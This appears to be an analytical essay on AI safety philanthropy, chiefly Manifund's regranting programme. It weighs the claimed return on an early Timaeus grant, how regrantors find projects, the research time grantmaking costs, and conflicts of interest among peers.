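The comparison makes sense only under Manifund's two stated assumptions, that all the donations in a year count as one funding round and that each round sells the same share of the organisation. If a company sells a tenth of itself for $600,000 one year and another tenth for $32 million three years later, its value has gone up about 53 times. The first investors' holding has grown by less, because every later sale of new shares reduces the fraction they own. Manifund's calculation omits this dilution. If donors had bought a fifth of Timaeus each year, three later rounds would have cut the regrantors' stake to about half its original share, and it would now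 be worth $3.9 million. The stake would be worth less than $5.2 million if donors had bought more than about 12 per cent each year.

The other inputs matter as much. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing the group needs.

| Assumption | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
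|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 | $7.6 million |
| Only the certain $108 million counts | 36 | $5.15 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 | $3.8 million |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133 | $19 million |
| Donors buy 20% each year, with dilution | 27 | $3.9 million |

Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest of Manifund's figures. The claim that Timaeus paid for the whole programme fails in three of the four alternatives, though only just in one. Nobody has measured how much of the credit Timaeus deserves, and Manifund offers its 20 per cent as a rough guess. One simplification works against the regrantors, because they gave before the Survival and Flourishing Fund did, when the project was riskier, and the earliest investors in a start-up usually get a better price.

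A bigger difficulty is that a later grant doesn't measure impact. Early investors in a start-up that raises money at a high price own something they may be able to sell, but when a nonprofit raises $160 million, a donor has only agreed to spend that much, and any benefit comes later. The grant is still some evidence of quality, since Coefficient Giving must have expected Resolution's work to be worth the money. But this is the opinion of one funder, and Resolution had no other at the start. The amount also reflects how much Coefficient Giving had available to spend. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and it says that it now encourages larger budgets for computing and salaries. An equally good organisation would have raised far less in 2023, so the funder's own growth explains part of the 53-fold increase.

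The calculation also doesn't favour regrantors over other donors. Because it treats all of the 2023 donations as one round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000 earned the same 53-fold return and would now be worth about $24 million. A donor could have backed Timaeus by giving to a fund that takes applications. If the regrantors did something special, it was to act a few months earlier, which the 53-fold figure doesn't take into account.

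Those few months may be most of what the grant achieved. Before any regrantor gave, the team had sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and to Lightspeed, another grant programme. Richardson thought the later funding would probably have come anyway, though he noted that it wasn't guaranteed. If he was right, the regrantors paid for several extra months of work by a small team in 2023 and made possible whatever followed from the early start. If the fund gave mainly because it trusted Hubinger's public endorsement, the regrantors achieved much more. Hoogland's belief that their support mattered is the best evidence available, but grantees usually speak well of their first backers, and he couldn't know what the fund would have decided without it.

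Manifund argues that even three months can be very valuable, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. But a head start in 2023 would help then only if the team is still months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Timaeus's later progress also depended on events outside the regrantors' control, such as Coefficient Giving's decision to make very large grants in 2026.

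Manifund also singled out Timaeus in hindsight. In an appeal for donations, Manifund (2026) argued that a few successes can prove the programme's value because this kind of giving depends on rare hits. It had asked an AI model to rank its past grants, and listed six of the model's top eight. The argument holds if one of the hits was worth more than everything the programme spent. But it doesn't show that the regrantors chose well, because a few of several hundred grants would have succeeded under almost any method of choosing them.

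Researchers took part in four of the six hits, but this is only weak evidence in their favour because several of the first regrantors were researchers. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who also heads the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 for the WMDP benchmark, which tests AI models for hazardous knowledge. Hubinger helped fund the other three, Timaeus, Apollo and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Weinberg and Kidd gave to Timaeus on his endorsement, so his knowledge probably influenced more money than he controlled. In a small way, he was also advising other grantmakers, which he could have done without a budget.

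### A housemate and a literature review

Robert Long is a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. In 2023 he had ideas for experiments that required access to the most advanced models, and he was unsure whether to ask the AI companies for it. Joel Becker, then a Manifund regrantor, heard him talking about this and thought his hesitation was "preposterous". In a comment on Long's *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Becker explained that he wanted Long to spend less time on podcasts and job applications, which took up about 20 hours a week. Becker rounded the five-week total of 100 hours up to 120 and gave $7,200, or $60 an hour.

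Long later told Manifund that the grant was "absolutely clutch". It helped him finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether AI systems' reports about themselves could be evidence of moral status. About a year after the grant he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long and Perez were already working on the paper when Becker gave the money, and Becker wrote that in some sense Long didn't need funding, so the grant probably sped up work that Long would have done anyway. But it was small, and Long hadn't asked for funding until Becker encouraged him to.

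This is the clearest case of finding a grant through personal contact, and technical knowledge played almost no part. Becker knew about the opportunity because he and Long had been housemates for a couple of months. He called himself "extremely out-of-my-depth" on the research and relied on Long to make sensible decisions. His 2023 profile said that he had no serious expertise in any particular area, and that his advantage as a regrantor was an unusually large professional network. He didn't join the evaluation group METR until 2025.

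Becker's network helped him find grants less than he had expected, and in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* he admitted that he had been "pretty wrong about my edge". Of his eight grants, one came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only Long's came from something he would have known without being a regrantor. He suspected that talking to people in person matters more than knowing many talented people, and he had been unusually isolated that year. His contacts also weren't in the habit of looking out for projects, and $50,000 was too little for the most ambitious suggestions, such as paying someone to start an organisation. A researcher who talks to colleagues and students every day avoids the isolation, but not the other two problems.

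A useful small grant may require little private knowledge. One example is the funding for the 2024 edition of a review of AI safety research. Gavin Leech of the consultancy Arb Research had helped write a popular guide to current projects in 2023 and wanted to update it. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech (2024) offered a basic version for $8,000 and a fuller one, with a polished report for policymakers, for $17,000. Nanda gave $8,000 and Kidd about $1,000. Nanda wrote that such lists help newcomers and that Leech had persuaded him enough people read the old one. He doubted much had changed since 2023, so he paid only for the basic version.

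The initial funding attracted more. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy learned of the project from a forum post by Chen, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave about $12,000. Manifund later wrote that Chen's post led Coefficient Giving to "fund the rest", which overstates how much it gave. Putz also pointed out that Leech could have applied to Open Philanthropy's open call for proposals. A larger funder might well have paid for the review if Leech had known to ask, although a formal application would have taken him more work.

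Leech published the new review in December 2024. It received about half as many upvotes as its predecessor on the forum LessWrong, and the report for policymakers never appeared because Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. Richardson said he would still have supported the grant if he had known the result, but that Nanda was less convinced it had been a particularly good one. Nanda's view deserves some weight because he knows the field better than Richardson and was less convinced even though he had a reason to defend his own decision. When he made the grant, he kept it small because he doubted how much had changed, which seems like sound technical judgment. But he didn't need contact with the field to find the project, since Leech had posted it publicly and many people in AI safety already knew the first edition.

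### People outside the network

If regrantors find grants among their students, colleagues and housemates, people who don't know them are at a disadvantage however good their work is. A talented student in a country with no alignment groups may never meet a regrantor. This is unfair to the student, and donors also lose out when the best projects are outside regrantors' circles. Becker guessed that regrantors mostly funded projects they had found outside the platform. He also warned that each regrantor hears of relatively few projects, so the quality of their grants will fall quickly once they have funded the best ones, and anyone judging by their first grants will overestimate what they could do with a bigger budget.

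Manifund replies that different regrantors know different people, so a well-chosen group can cover much of the field. In 2025 it said it wanted regrantors from different cities, subjects and types of organisation, and from rival AI companies. Kidd, for example, is an Australian citizen who regularly attends AI safety conferences in Australia. He paid for a weekend course there partly because he expected to know the local talent better than other funders. He had got to know it by travelling, running MATS and meeting people. He was more hesitant on technical questions. When he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme for speculative basic research, he wrote that he didn't know how to evaluate such research and would rather defer to experts.

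The grants from the 2025 cycle only partly support the reply. Five regrantors gave to Forethought, which received $365,000, and four gave to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and received $135,000. Together, the two organisations received a quarter of the cycle's money. Projects with at least four regrantors received more than a third, about $750,000, according to Manifund's index. People whose networks barely overlapped would not often agree on the same well-known organisations. Agreement among several informed people is still a good sign about a project, and Richardson liked it in the case of Timaeus. The less familiar projects mostly received small sums, such as the roughly $5,000 that Kidd gave towards travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference.

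One large exception was Becker's $150,000 grant to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney that no other regrantor funded. He wrote that his colleagues, especially Nate Rush, had heavily influenced his opinion of it. By then he was doing technical work at an AI organisation, and his daily contacts seem to have given him the kind of lead he had hoped for in 2023 but mostly hadn't found.

Open applications can also bring regrantors projects from people they don't know. Neuronpedia, which now provides interpretability tools used by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund's site. Its first funders, Chen and Abramovitch, are not researchers. Manifund says it plans to look for applicants more actively, perhaps by paying scouts or by building a database of everyone in AI safety and using language models to decide whom to invite. That might reach people no regrantor has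 met, but the regrantor would lack a mentor's private knowledge of them and would have to judge their proposals much as a program officer would.

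## What grantmaking costs a researcher in time

A regrantor who judges strangers' proposals the way a program officer would needs as much time as a program officer, and a working researcher has to take that time from something else. She loses the value of the best other use of those hours, which might be running an experiment or reading a student's draft two weeks sooner.

### The hours on record

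Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund until 2023, wrote that its managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week, and she suspected the figure was falling. Over 50 weeks that is 150 to 500 hours, or roughly 8 to 25 per cent of a full-time job. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linchuan Zhang, 2023), from the same year, one of the managers estimated that the work took around 1.5 full-time equivalents in total for about 250 grants a year. If nine people shared that work, each would have done six or seven hours a week.

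Manifund asks for much less time, ideally at least five hours a month. That is at least 60 hours a year, or about 3 per cent of a full-time job.

A Survival and Flourishing Fund round is supposed to take each recommender 30 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has consistently spent more, sometimes several times more, even though he knew the process and had assessed many of the applicants before. In an earlier round, which he described in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, meetings alone took 9 to 12 hours. He had well over 100 charities to evaluate, read most of the applications once, and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone with even the promising applicants.

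Zach, a first-time recommender in 2026, complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the compulsory tasks took much more than 30 hours. One task was to spend an hour skimming 150 to 200 applications and scoring his interest in each, which allows about 20 seconds per application. The company that runs the process replied that recommenders only had to form opinions on 50 proposals, and that the required work was the same as in 2025 apart from about 80 more proposals to skim. But forming 50 opinions in 30 hours allows only 36 minutes for each, with no time left for meetings.

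Recommenders also have reasons to work longer than the fund requires. Zach thought he could have made good recommendations in 30 hours if he had been free to work in his own way. However, a recommender's share of the money is settled at the end and tends to rise with the time he puts in, so anyone who wants more influence has to work longer. Mowshowitz pointed out that the sums can rival a recommender's lifetime earnings, which makes 30 hours seem absurdly short. He deals with this by reminding himself that people trust him to evaluate charities because he spends his time understanding things and writing about them. Similarly, if reviewing crowds out a researcher's own work for long enough, she loses the knowledge that made her a good choice to review grants.

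Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, told evaluators on his new platform to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work and another 20 to 30 hours for each quarterly round, or 120 to 170 hours in a first full year. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, so one who directs $1 million would earn $20,000. The fee may persuade a researcher to take part, but the field still loses the research she would have done in that time.

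### Interruptions, deadlines and messages

Sixty hours of grantmaking probably harms research more when it is scattered through the year in half-hour pieces than when it is done in two quiet weeks. Mowshowitz complained that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made recommenders do many things in small chunks, which took up a large part of the basic time commitment.

Bergal's fund had a similar problem, partly because it switched to rolling applications. It used to run three application rounds a year, and managers could plan around a busy stretch in each. Bergal pushed for the change and still thinks it was right. It brought in good projects that other funders couldn't consider, but it also required managers with other jobs to meet more separate deadlines and work more steadily. She wrote that even extremely conscientious people find that hard, especially when nobody manages them or holds them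 to account.

Applicants also lost time waiting for decisions. The fund's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, and its all-time mean was 54 days. A researcher waiting to hear whether she can leave her job may lose more working time than the fund manager saves by delaying the decision.

Bergal spent much more of her own time on an application when the manager investigating it was new, so she had more work each time a researcher left to concentrate on research.

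Applicants also seek out people with money to give. On Neel Nanda's public regrantor profile on Manifund, a comment that a moderator removed in late 2026 has been replaced by a notice that Manifund has asked people not to post requests for donations there. Moderators can do little about requests made by email or in conversation at conferences.

### When the grants are worth the hours

Grantmaking is a good use of a researcher's time when

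budget × improvement > hours × value of a research hour.

Suppose a researcher has a $100,000 budget, and each dollar she grants does 10 per cent more good than it would have done with the next-best allocator, who might be a program officer or another regrantor. Her grants then do $10,000 more good than the alternative. If they took 60 hours, that is about $167 an hour. She should make the grants only if an hour of her research is worth less than that, measured by what a donor should be willing to pay for one more hour of it.

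Research is hard to price, but one of the managers in Zhang's question session tried. An alignment researcher who is only just worth funding costs about $100,000 a year. The manager thought that a decent number of people would be worth ten times as much, and that someone worth a hundred times as much would be rare but conceivable. Over a 2,000-hour year, these figures come to $50, $500 and $5,000 an hour. They are very rough, as the manager acknowledged, and may now be too low. The manager warned that a dollar would be worth less if new billionaires started giving, and AI safety donors have far more to spend than they had in 2023.

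For a pooled fund, the calculation uses the hours of all its managers. From March 2022 to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. If nine managers each worked 6 hours a week for 50 weeks, they would have worked 2,700 hours in total, or about three hours per application, including time spent running the fund. A 10 per cent improvement in the value of the grants would then be worth $337 per hour of their work. The figure would be $674 if they each worked 3 hours a week and $202 if they worked 10.

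The table shows how large the improvement has to be for the grants to be worth the time. The regrantors' budgets are those Manifund has proposed for 2026. The last row uses the average sum per recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and assumes 90 hours, three times the official figure.

| Grantmaker | Budget | Hours | Needed if research is worth $50 an hour | $500 an hour | $5,000 an hour |
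|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantor, small budget | $50,000 | 60 | 6% | 60% | 600% |
| Regrantor, standard budget | $100,000 | 60 | 3% | 30% | 300% |
| Regrantor, proven record | $200,000 | 60 | 1.5% | 15% | 150% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, whole team | $9.1 million | 2,700 | 1.5% | 15% | 150% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender | $2.9 million | 90 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 16% |

Doubling the hours or halving the budget doubles the improvement needed to justify the researcher's time. A donor knows the budget in advance and can guess the hours to within a factor of two or three. The value of the researcher's time varies much more, though the donor probably has some idea whether she is a promising beginner or one of the best people in the field. The improvement is the hardest to estimate and usually determines whether grantmaking is a good use of her time. It could be several hundred per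 cent if she finds another Timaeus, and it is negative if she funds her friends' mediocre projects. If it were only the 3 per cent that Li estimated for close reviewers in medicine, her work on a $100,000 budget would be worth $50 an hour, just enough to justify the time of someone barely worth funding as a researcher. Her advantage over a generalist could be larger than that 3 per cent.

Donors who choose the most famous researchers are therefore choosing those whose grants must do the most good to make up for lost research time. If an hour of their time is worth $5,000, each dollar from a standard budget would have to do four times as much good as it would have done elsewhere. A competent researcher who knows the subject is a safer choice, since prestige did not improve the forecasts that Franzoni and colleagues studied. One of the managers in Zhang's session similarly said that the very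 top scientists might not be the right people to chair the fund, but that the job called for "second-raters" who could quickly understand a wide range of technical work.

Grantmaking time should also be weighed against the particular research hours it replaces, which may be worth less than a researcher's average hour. Bergal had a second job at Open Philanthropy, and a manager in the same session suggested that, naively, her fifth hour on the fund ought to matter more than her fortieth hour at Open Philanthropy, but admitted not knowing enough about her projects to be sure. Joel Becker wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that regranting "really was a time-suck", but that he loved doing it instead of reading yet another post that had no bearing on any decision. If grantmaking mostly replaces that kind of reading, it takes very little away from research. It takes away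 more if it breaks up the mornings when a researcher does her best thinking.

A grant recommender with nearly $3 million to direct can easily justify spending 30 hours on grantmaking, but her ninetieth hour is only worthwhile if it changes where some of the money goes.

### Bergal's doubt and Manifund's reply

Bergal's fund had trouble hiring managers, especially in technical alignment, because people wanted to concentrate on their own work. She partly blamed herself, because she was "not sold" on the idea that people doing good direct work should also become fund managers, and so wasn't very good at persuading them. Others on the fund disagreed. She had similar doubts about her own role, and a manager in Zhang's session attributed some of the fund's past problems to Bergal's uncertainty about whether its work was more valuable than her day job.

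Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger both joined the fund as permanent managers and left before Bergal stepped down. She wrote that managers had generally left to prioritise their other work, but didn't give each person's reasons. Both men took Manifund budgets in 2023, so they evidently hadn't given up on grantmaking, and they may have objected to the workload more than to the task. Going from six hours a week to five hours a month cuts the time by 80 per cent, and a regrantor has no queue of applications to clear. Gleave and Hubinger may also have liked deciding alone, but the lighter commitment must have made the role easier to accept.

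Nanda is more enthusiastic about grantmaking than Bergal was. He agreed with an Effective Altruism Forum user who argued that people with technical skills should give more weight to becoming grantmakers, and said he would love to see more talented ones. That argument was about choosing a full-time career, but Nanda has kept his research job while regranting since at least 2024, which suggests he thinks a researcher can do both, or at least one who leads a team.

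Manifund told donors in 2025 that regranting "doesn't take an expert away from their day job". That is fair if the alternative is hiring the expert as a program officer, since a regrantor doesn't have to resign, and 60 hours a year is a small loss. Bergal's objection applies much more strongly to her own fund, where a manager working six hours a week gave up 300 hours a year. But even a regrantor's grants have to be enough of an improvement to make up for the lost research time. As the table shows, a regrantor with $100,000 to give, whose research is worth $500 an hour, has to do 30 per cent better than the alternative.

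Manifund also concedes part of Bergal's point by preferring regrantors who are "more of a manager than a researcher." Managers hear about more opportunities, and they probably lose less by regranting. A team lead already spends the day in meetings and reading other people's results, so one more conversation about a project changes little. The same conversation is more disruptive for someone who needs four uninterrupted hours to write a proof or debug a training run. People like Nanda and Ethan Perez, who supervise research, therefore give up less by regranting than people who do the research themselves.

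### When busy regrantors don't put in the hours

A regrantor who accepts a budget and then can't find the time still has to spend the money. She is unlikely to interview ten unknown applicants, because recommending one large grant to an organisation she already trusts is much easier.

In his review of Manifund's past grants, Richardson picked out three that he thought were a poor fit for regranting. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, for a confidential benchmark. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at his own organisation, and Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management in Europe. Austin Chen added that each was a large grant from a single "extraordinarily busy" regrantor to an established organisation that already had plenty of money.

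If a regrantor spends two hours giving away $100,000, a 10 per cent improvement in how the money is used is worth $5,000 an hour, enough to justify interrupting almost anybody's work. But much of a grantmaker's time goes on finding and checking projects that others have missed, so the improvement is likely to shrink if she spends fewer hours. Other funders already know an established organisation, for example, and may well have paid for the same work, in which case the improvement is zero and the two hours were wasted.

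Chen did not think the pattern was necessarily bad. He argued that it is sometimes right to stake a whole budget on one bet, and that an organisation with a good record may use an extra dollar better than a new one would. He added that busy people are usually busy because they are competent and well connected. He also admitted that famous regrantors make it easier for Manifund to raise money and make the programme seem more legitimate, though he didn't want to give this too much weight. This benefits Manifund, but donors shouldn't give it any weight if the famous regrantor has no time to look for grants.

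His point about competence is stronger when the regrantor's main job has already taught her what she needs to know. When Richardson asked, Gleave still supported his grant. He said that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the EU, and that it could not take Open Philanthropy's money. If he was right, he had found a funding gap without many extra hours of work. Richardson worried that SaferAI's leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing, but Gleave had raised the same concern in his own comments, so he hadn't missed it for lack of time. Manifund now says that quite busy people can be great regrantors, especially if their jobs bring them good opportunities.

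Regrantors in the 2025 cycle varied widely in how many grants they made. According to Manifund's grant index, Perez made two, and $100,000 of his $110,000 went to Forethought. Richard Ngo made three and gave $100,000 of his $120,000 to Apart Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, and noted that this wasn't the kind of work he had meant to fund. Nanda, who was also leading a team at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 to Forethought and made 21 other grants, most of them for $20,000 or less. If he spent five hours a month on grantmaking, he would have had 75 hours over the 15-month cycle, or about three and a half hours per grant. That is close to the Long-Term Future Fund's average for each application.

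A regrantor can make a large grant to a known organisation without being careless. Perez wrote that Forethought had been one of the biggest influences on his safety research and had raised areas that he and some of his collaborators hadn't considered, so he had effectively vetted it as part of his job. His comment doesn't show whether Forethought would have got the money anyway.

### What comes back to the research

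Perez's reading served both his research and his grantmaking, so hours like that shouldn't count fully as time lost from research. Suppose a researcher would have spent 20 of her 60 grantmaking hours reading about the same projects anyway. She loses only 40 hours of research, so a 10 per cent improvement on $100,000 is worth $250 per lost hour instead of $167.

Applications also describe unpublished work. Bergal found that reading them gave her a sense of what people in the field wanted to work on, which helped her spot possible funding opportunities in her job at Open Philanthropy. A researcher could benefit more directly, by learning that another team is about to run her experiment or that someone has found a flaw in a method she was planning to use. But confidentiality limits how she can use this knowledge. Lightcone Commons, for example, admits only people it trusts to keep applicants'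 information confidential. She can drop a project that another team has nearly finished, but she can't pass their idea on to her students.

Fund managers can also learn by arguing with one another, but they tend to stop when they are overworked. Bergal said her fund changed from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine" as applications increased. One of its managers said in Zhang's session that by September 2023 they had so many requests that they hardly had time to discuss grants. The work therefore became less useful to them as it took more effort.

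Becker had donated to charity before without thinking very hard about it. Regranting, where he made decisions in public under his own name, forced him to examine his reasoning because he felt responsible for whether projects happened and didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers. Manifund cites him as evidence that regranting develops people, since he started in 2023 and joined METR's technical staff in 2025. He had already run a prestigious fellowship by then, so he might well have joined METR without regranting.

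### AI tools and longer queues

AI tools have made each application faster to review, but the number of applications has also grown. In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "only helps so much". By 2026 he thought that better tools, including AI ones, helped a lot, and that improvements made during the round were already making a big difference, but he still felt very short of time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had about 200 proposals to consider that year, up from about 120 in 2025, and he thought the process was clearly breaking down because nobody could keep track of so many.

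Zach was less impressed by the tools. He doesn't think he read any application in full, and he said recommenders often worked from AI summaries because the applications were too long. He would have preferred shorter applications that people read. The company behind the process replied that shorter forms would attract more low-effort submissions, which would compete for the same limited attention. If the company is right, making applications easier to write would take more of the recommenders' time.

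Habryka is trying to reduce how much each evaluator has to review. Staff at Lightcone Commons rate every application before the evaluators see it, and evaluators get AI tools with a generous usage budget. Evaluators can also ignore anything outside their expertise, as Mowshowitz plans to do. This should suit a researcher who wants to assess only a dozen interpretability proposals. But even with all this help, Habryka's minimum is 20 to 30 hours a round, and there are four rounds a year.

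AI could also change the value of a researcher's time. In 2023 a Long-Term Future Fund manager suggested that by 2028 it might be possible to buy valuable research labour from AI systems. Each donated dollar would then pay for more research, so a grantmaker whose decisions were 10 per cent better than the alternative could justify spending more of her time on grantmaking.

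## Judging peers who are also friends, rivals and future colleagues

Alignment is a small field, so many applicants are already the grantmaker's friends or soon will be, and faster reviewing doesn't make it easier to turn them down. In 2024 Kidd disclosed on Manifund that he was an unpaid adviser to one applicant's organisation, and that the applicant had recently invited him to speak at a conference. People who work at funded organisations can also become grantmakers. After Leopold Aschenbrenner's grant to Epoch AI, Manifund asked Tamay Besiroglu, who came from Epoch, to be a regrantor. A researcher who rejects a colleague's proposal this year may want him as a co-author next year, or find him reviewing her paper, hiring for a job she wants or making grants.

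The evidence on how these relationships affect grant decisions is all testimony. A few grantmakers and applicants have described the pressures they felt, mostly in forum posts, but nobody has measured how often those pressures changed who got money. The most useful list of awkward situations is in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Request for Feedback*, a conflict-of-interest policy that Oliver Habryka drafted and posted for comment in 2020. Besides rules on disclosure and recusal, it has an addendum on relationships that could cloud a manager's judgment in ways no fixed rule would catch.

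### Saying no to someone you like

Habryka asked managers to consider disclosing when they owed an applicant a major favour. The applicant might have supported the manager through a bad time or made a large donation to her organisation. She may judge his project accurately and still approve it, because a refusal would feel ungrateful.

He also mentioned applicants who are very early in their careers or in serious financial trouble. A manager who knows such a person can stop asking whether $30,000 would do more good elsewhere and start asking whether she can let him miss his rent. The people who would otherwise have received the money are easier to disappoint, since she may never learn who they are.

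One commenter couldn't imagine voting objectively on a housemate or close friend, especially one who desperately needed the money. Another replied that chief executives regularly fire people they have worked and even lived with. But a regrantor has less reason to be strict, because she loses very little when a friend's project quietly fails, whereas a chief executive suffers if a bad employee stays.

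In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Linch Zhang, then a new part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that he made a conscious effort not to become too friendly with grantees. He also thought they were wrong to feel grateful to him, because the money wasn't his and he didn't want "a culture of patronage and favors". Keeping a distance may suit a generalist with a day job elsewhere, but an alignment researcher can hardly do it. She would have to avoid her own students and collaborators, who are also the people most likely to tell her about good projects.

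Controlling grant money gives a researcher's opinions more weight than they deserve. Zhang warned that applicants can change their plans too readily after a quick comment from a grantmaker. A student who used to argue with a senior researcher about his experiments may stop arguing once she funds them.

### Flattery, and bad news that stops arriving

James Özden's *What I didn't expect about being a funder* (2026) gives the fullest account of how people treat someone with money to give. Özden is a full-time funder with a particular interest in animals, not an alignment researcher. Almost from one month to the next, he noticed people wanting to "catch up" or get his feedback. They listened more closely, agreed with him more and laughed at jokes he says are not good. He worried about the effect on his ego and began to suspect the motives of old acquaintances who wanted to meet, though he could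 hardly blame them because he had done the same when he ran nonprofits. One reader replied that people had advised him to study flashcards of funders' faces before a big conference so he could recognize them.

Joel Becker had also feared that people would relate to him differently, because it had happened to him before. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he wrote that he saw only a little of this as a regrantor and felt able to handle it. His budget was $50,000, which may have been too small to attract much flattery.

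Guarded talk probably does more harm. Özden always seems to hear bad news about an organisation from somebody else, such as another funder or a friend, and he cuts the goals that most groups send him by at least half before judging them. A researcher normally hears bad news directly, such as when a colleague tells her over lunch that his method stopped working on a larger model. He may keep that to himself if he hopes to get $40,000 from her next month. Giving her a budget can therefore cut her off from some of the private knowledge that made her worth choosing as a grantmaker. Her research could also suffer if grantees go easy on the weak points in her next paper.

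Özden trusts organisations more when they tell him about their failures, and he says so publicly in the hope that more of them will, though applicants have to believe him first. Stein-Perlman (2026), who advises donors, warns new grantmakers in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* that people will sometimes mislead them to get money. He advises them to accept missing a few opportunities in return for being harder to exploit.

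### Rivals and old quarrels

Habryka's addendum also covers ill will. A manager might have quarrelled with the applicant, perhaps at length on social media, or might associate him with a group she has long opposed. Every proposal leaves gaps, and a quarrel can affect how she interprets them. If a proposal includes no control experiment, she may assume a friend ran out of space but an old opponent is careless.

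A grantmaker who competes with an applicant has something to lose by funding them. Habryka imagined one manager who is building a forecasting platform and has to assess another aimed at the same users, and a second whose organisation competes with the applicant's for donations. In both cases a grant to the applicant hurts the manager, perhaps more if the project is excellent. Habryka knows this position himself, since he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which raises money from some of the same funders as the people he assesses.

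A rival's low score is hard to interpret because it may reflect real flaws in the proposal. In the medical school competition, experts were harsh on proposals close to their own work even when the proposals were anonymous. The rival herself may not know whether she is responding to the flaws or to the rivalry.

Funders can reduce the problem by deciding in advance that competition is welcome. In Zhang's 2023 question session, a Long-Term Future Fund manager said that projects competing with existing ones "seem great", because the existing project suggests the problem is worth working on and is unlikely to have found the best approach. The manager was more hesitant about work that several groups can't do at once, such as persuading one state government to adopt a particular rule. This exception is reasonable, but a grantmaker judging a rival would also find it the most convenient argument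 for rejection, and she might sincerely believe it. None of these grantmakers admits to marking down a competitor, but few people would admit to that even if they had done it.

### Refusals without reasons

Rejected applicants can also make trouble for the person who rejected them. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who has also made grants part time, wrote in comments on Zhang's post that telling applicants why they failed takes little time, but they may get very angry, and wording the message carefully enough to prevent that takes a lot of time. If it sounds insulting, they might call you "an asshole to everyone they talk to for the next five years", which could interfere with other things you hoped to do. Another commenter, Larks, didn't want annoyed applicants to ambush him at conferences.

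Zhang reported that when grantmakers seriously consider a project and reject it, they usually doubt the applicant more than the idea, and it is hard to tell someone politely that he isn't good enough.

The fear may be exaggerated. Vincent van der Holst had put about 50 hours into proposals and received four refusals without feedback. He wrote under the same post that "No" was harder to swallow than "No, because...". A stranger then told him that his pitch was "really bad" and explained why at length. Van der Holst thanked him and asked for a call. But the stranger had first said that nobody liked him and that he didn't work for any effective altruism organisation, so he had little to lose, whereas a working researcher might have to share an office with the applicant.

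Some people who asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for policy work said the fund told them it saw serious risks but couldn't say what they were. In other cases, the fund reportedly wanted to support a project but an anonymous person had objected, and the applicant couldn't learn who or why. Without these details, applicants can't correct mistakes or point out that an objector is a competitor or an old enemy.

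Asya Bergal, who led the fund at the time, confirmed that it had sometimes turned projects down because of what an individual had said, without telling the applicant, to protect that person's privacy. She thought it reasonable to consult other people in policy, who know more than the fund does and whose own work can suffer if somebody else's project goes badly. Habryka added that the fund would normally back a project if one manager was excited about it, and that it rarely asked more than one or two outside experts. But he said that in policy and biosecurity it probably wouldn't make a grant if the expert was negative, which means one anonymous peer could come close to deciding the outcome.

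People speak more frankly about a colleague who won't find out, and funders sometimes need to hear it. Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, lists anonymised cases in which a manager found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. He gives several reasons for not publishing refusals: it could look like "punching down", put good applicants off, or lead other funders to copy one team's subjective opinion. But he also describes an applicant whose history had worried him slightly and whom another funder supported without the same checks. When he followed up, he was fairly sure none of his worries had come true.

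Private opinions can also spread between funders. By 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been sharing information about applicants somewhat systematically for about a year. A commenter on Zhang's post objected that a criticism too private or unfair to publish is no fairer when it circulates among the few people who control the money. Zhang would keep an applicant's confidences, such as a family tragedy, but would share his judgment of the applicant's character. If that judgment is wrong, several funders may reject the applicant, who may never learn why.

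Applicants have good reason to keep quiet about this. Bergal thought people were especially wary of criticising funders in public, and Zhang said people might be scared to make even justified criticisms when there is only one funder or a few.

### Public praise and private criticism

The applicant and the rest of the field can read what Manifund's regrantors write about a grant. Praise helps both the applicant and the regrantor. Jesse Hoogland believed that public backing had helped Timaeus raise more money. Becker was the first donor to nearly all the projects he funded. Most later received significant funding from others, and several other regrantors wrote that they agreed with his reasoning or deferred to it. He took this as a sign that his peers valued his judgment, which eased his early self-doubt. Some later donors may have followed his endorsement, while others presumably just liked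 the same projects.

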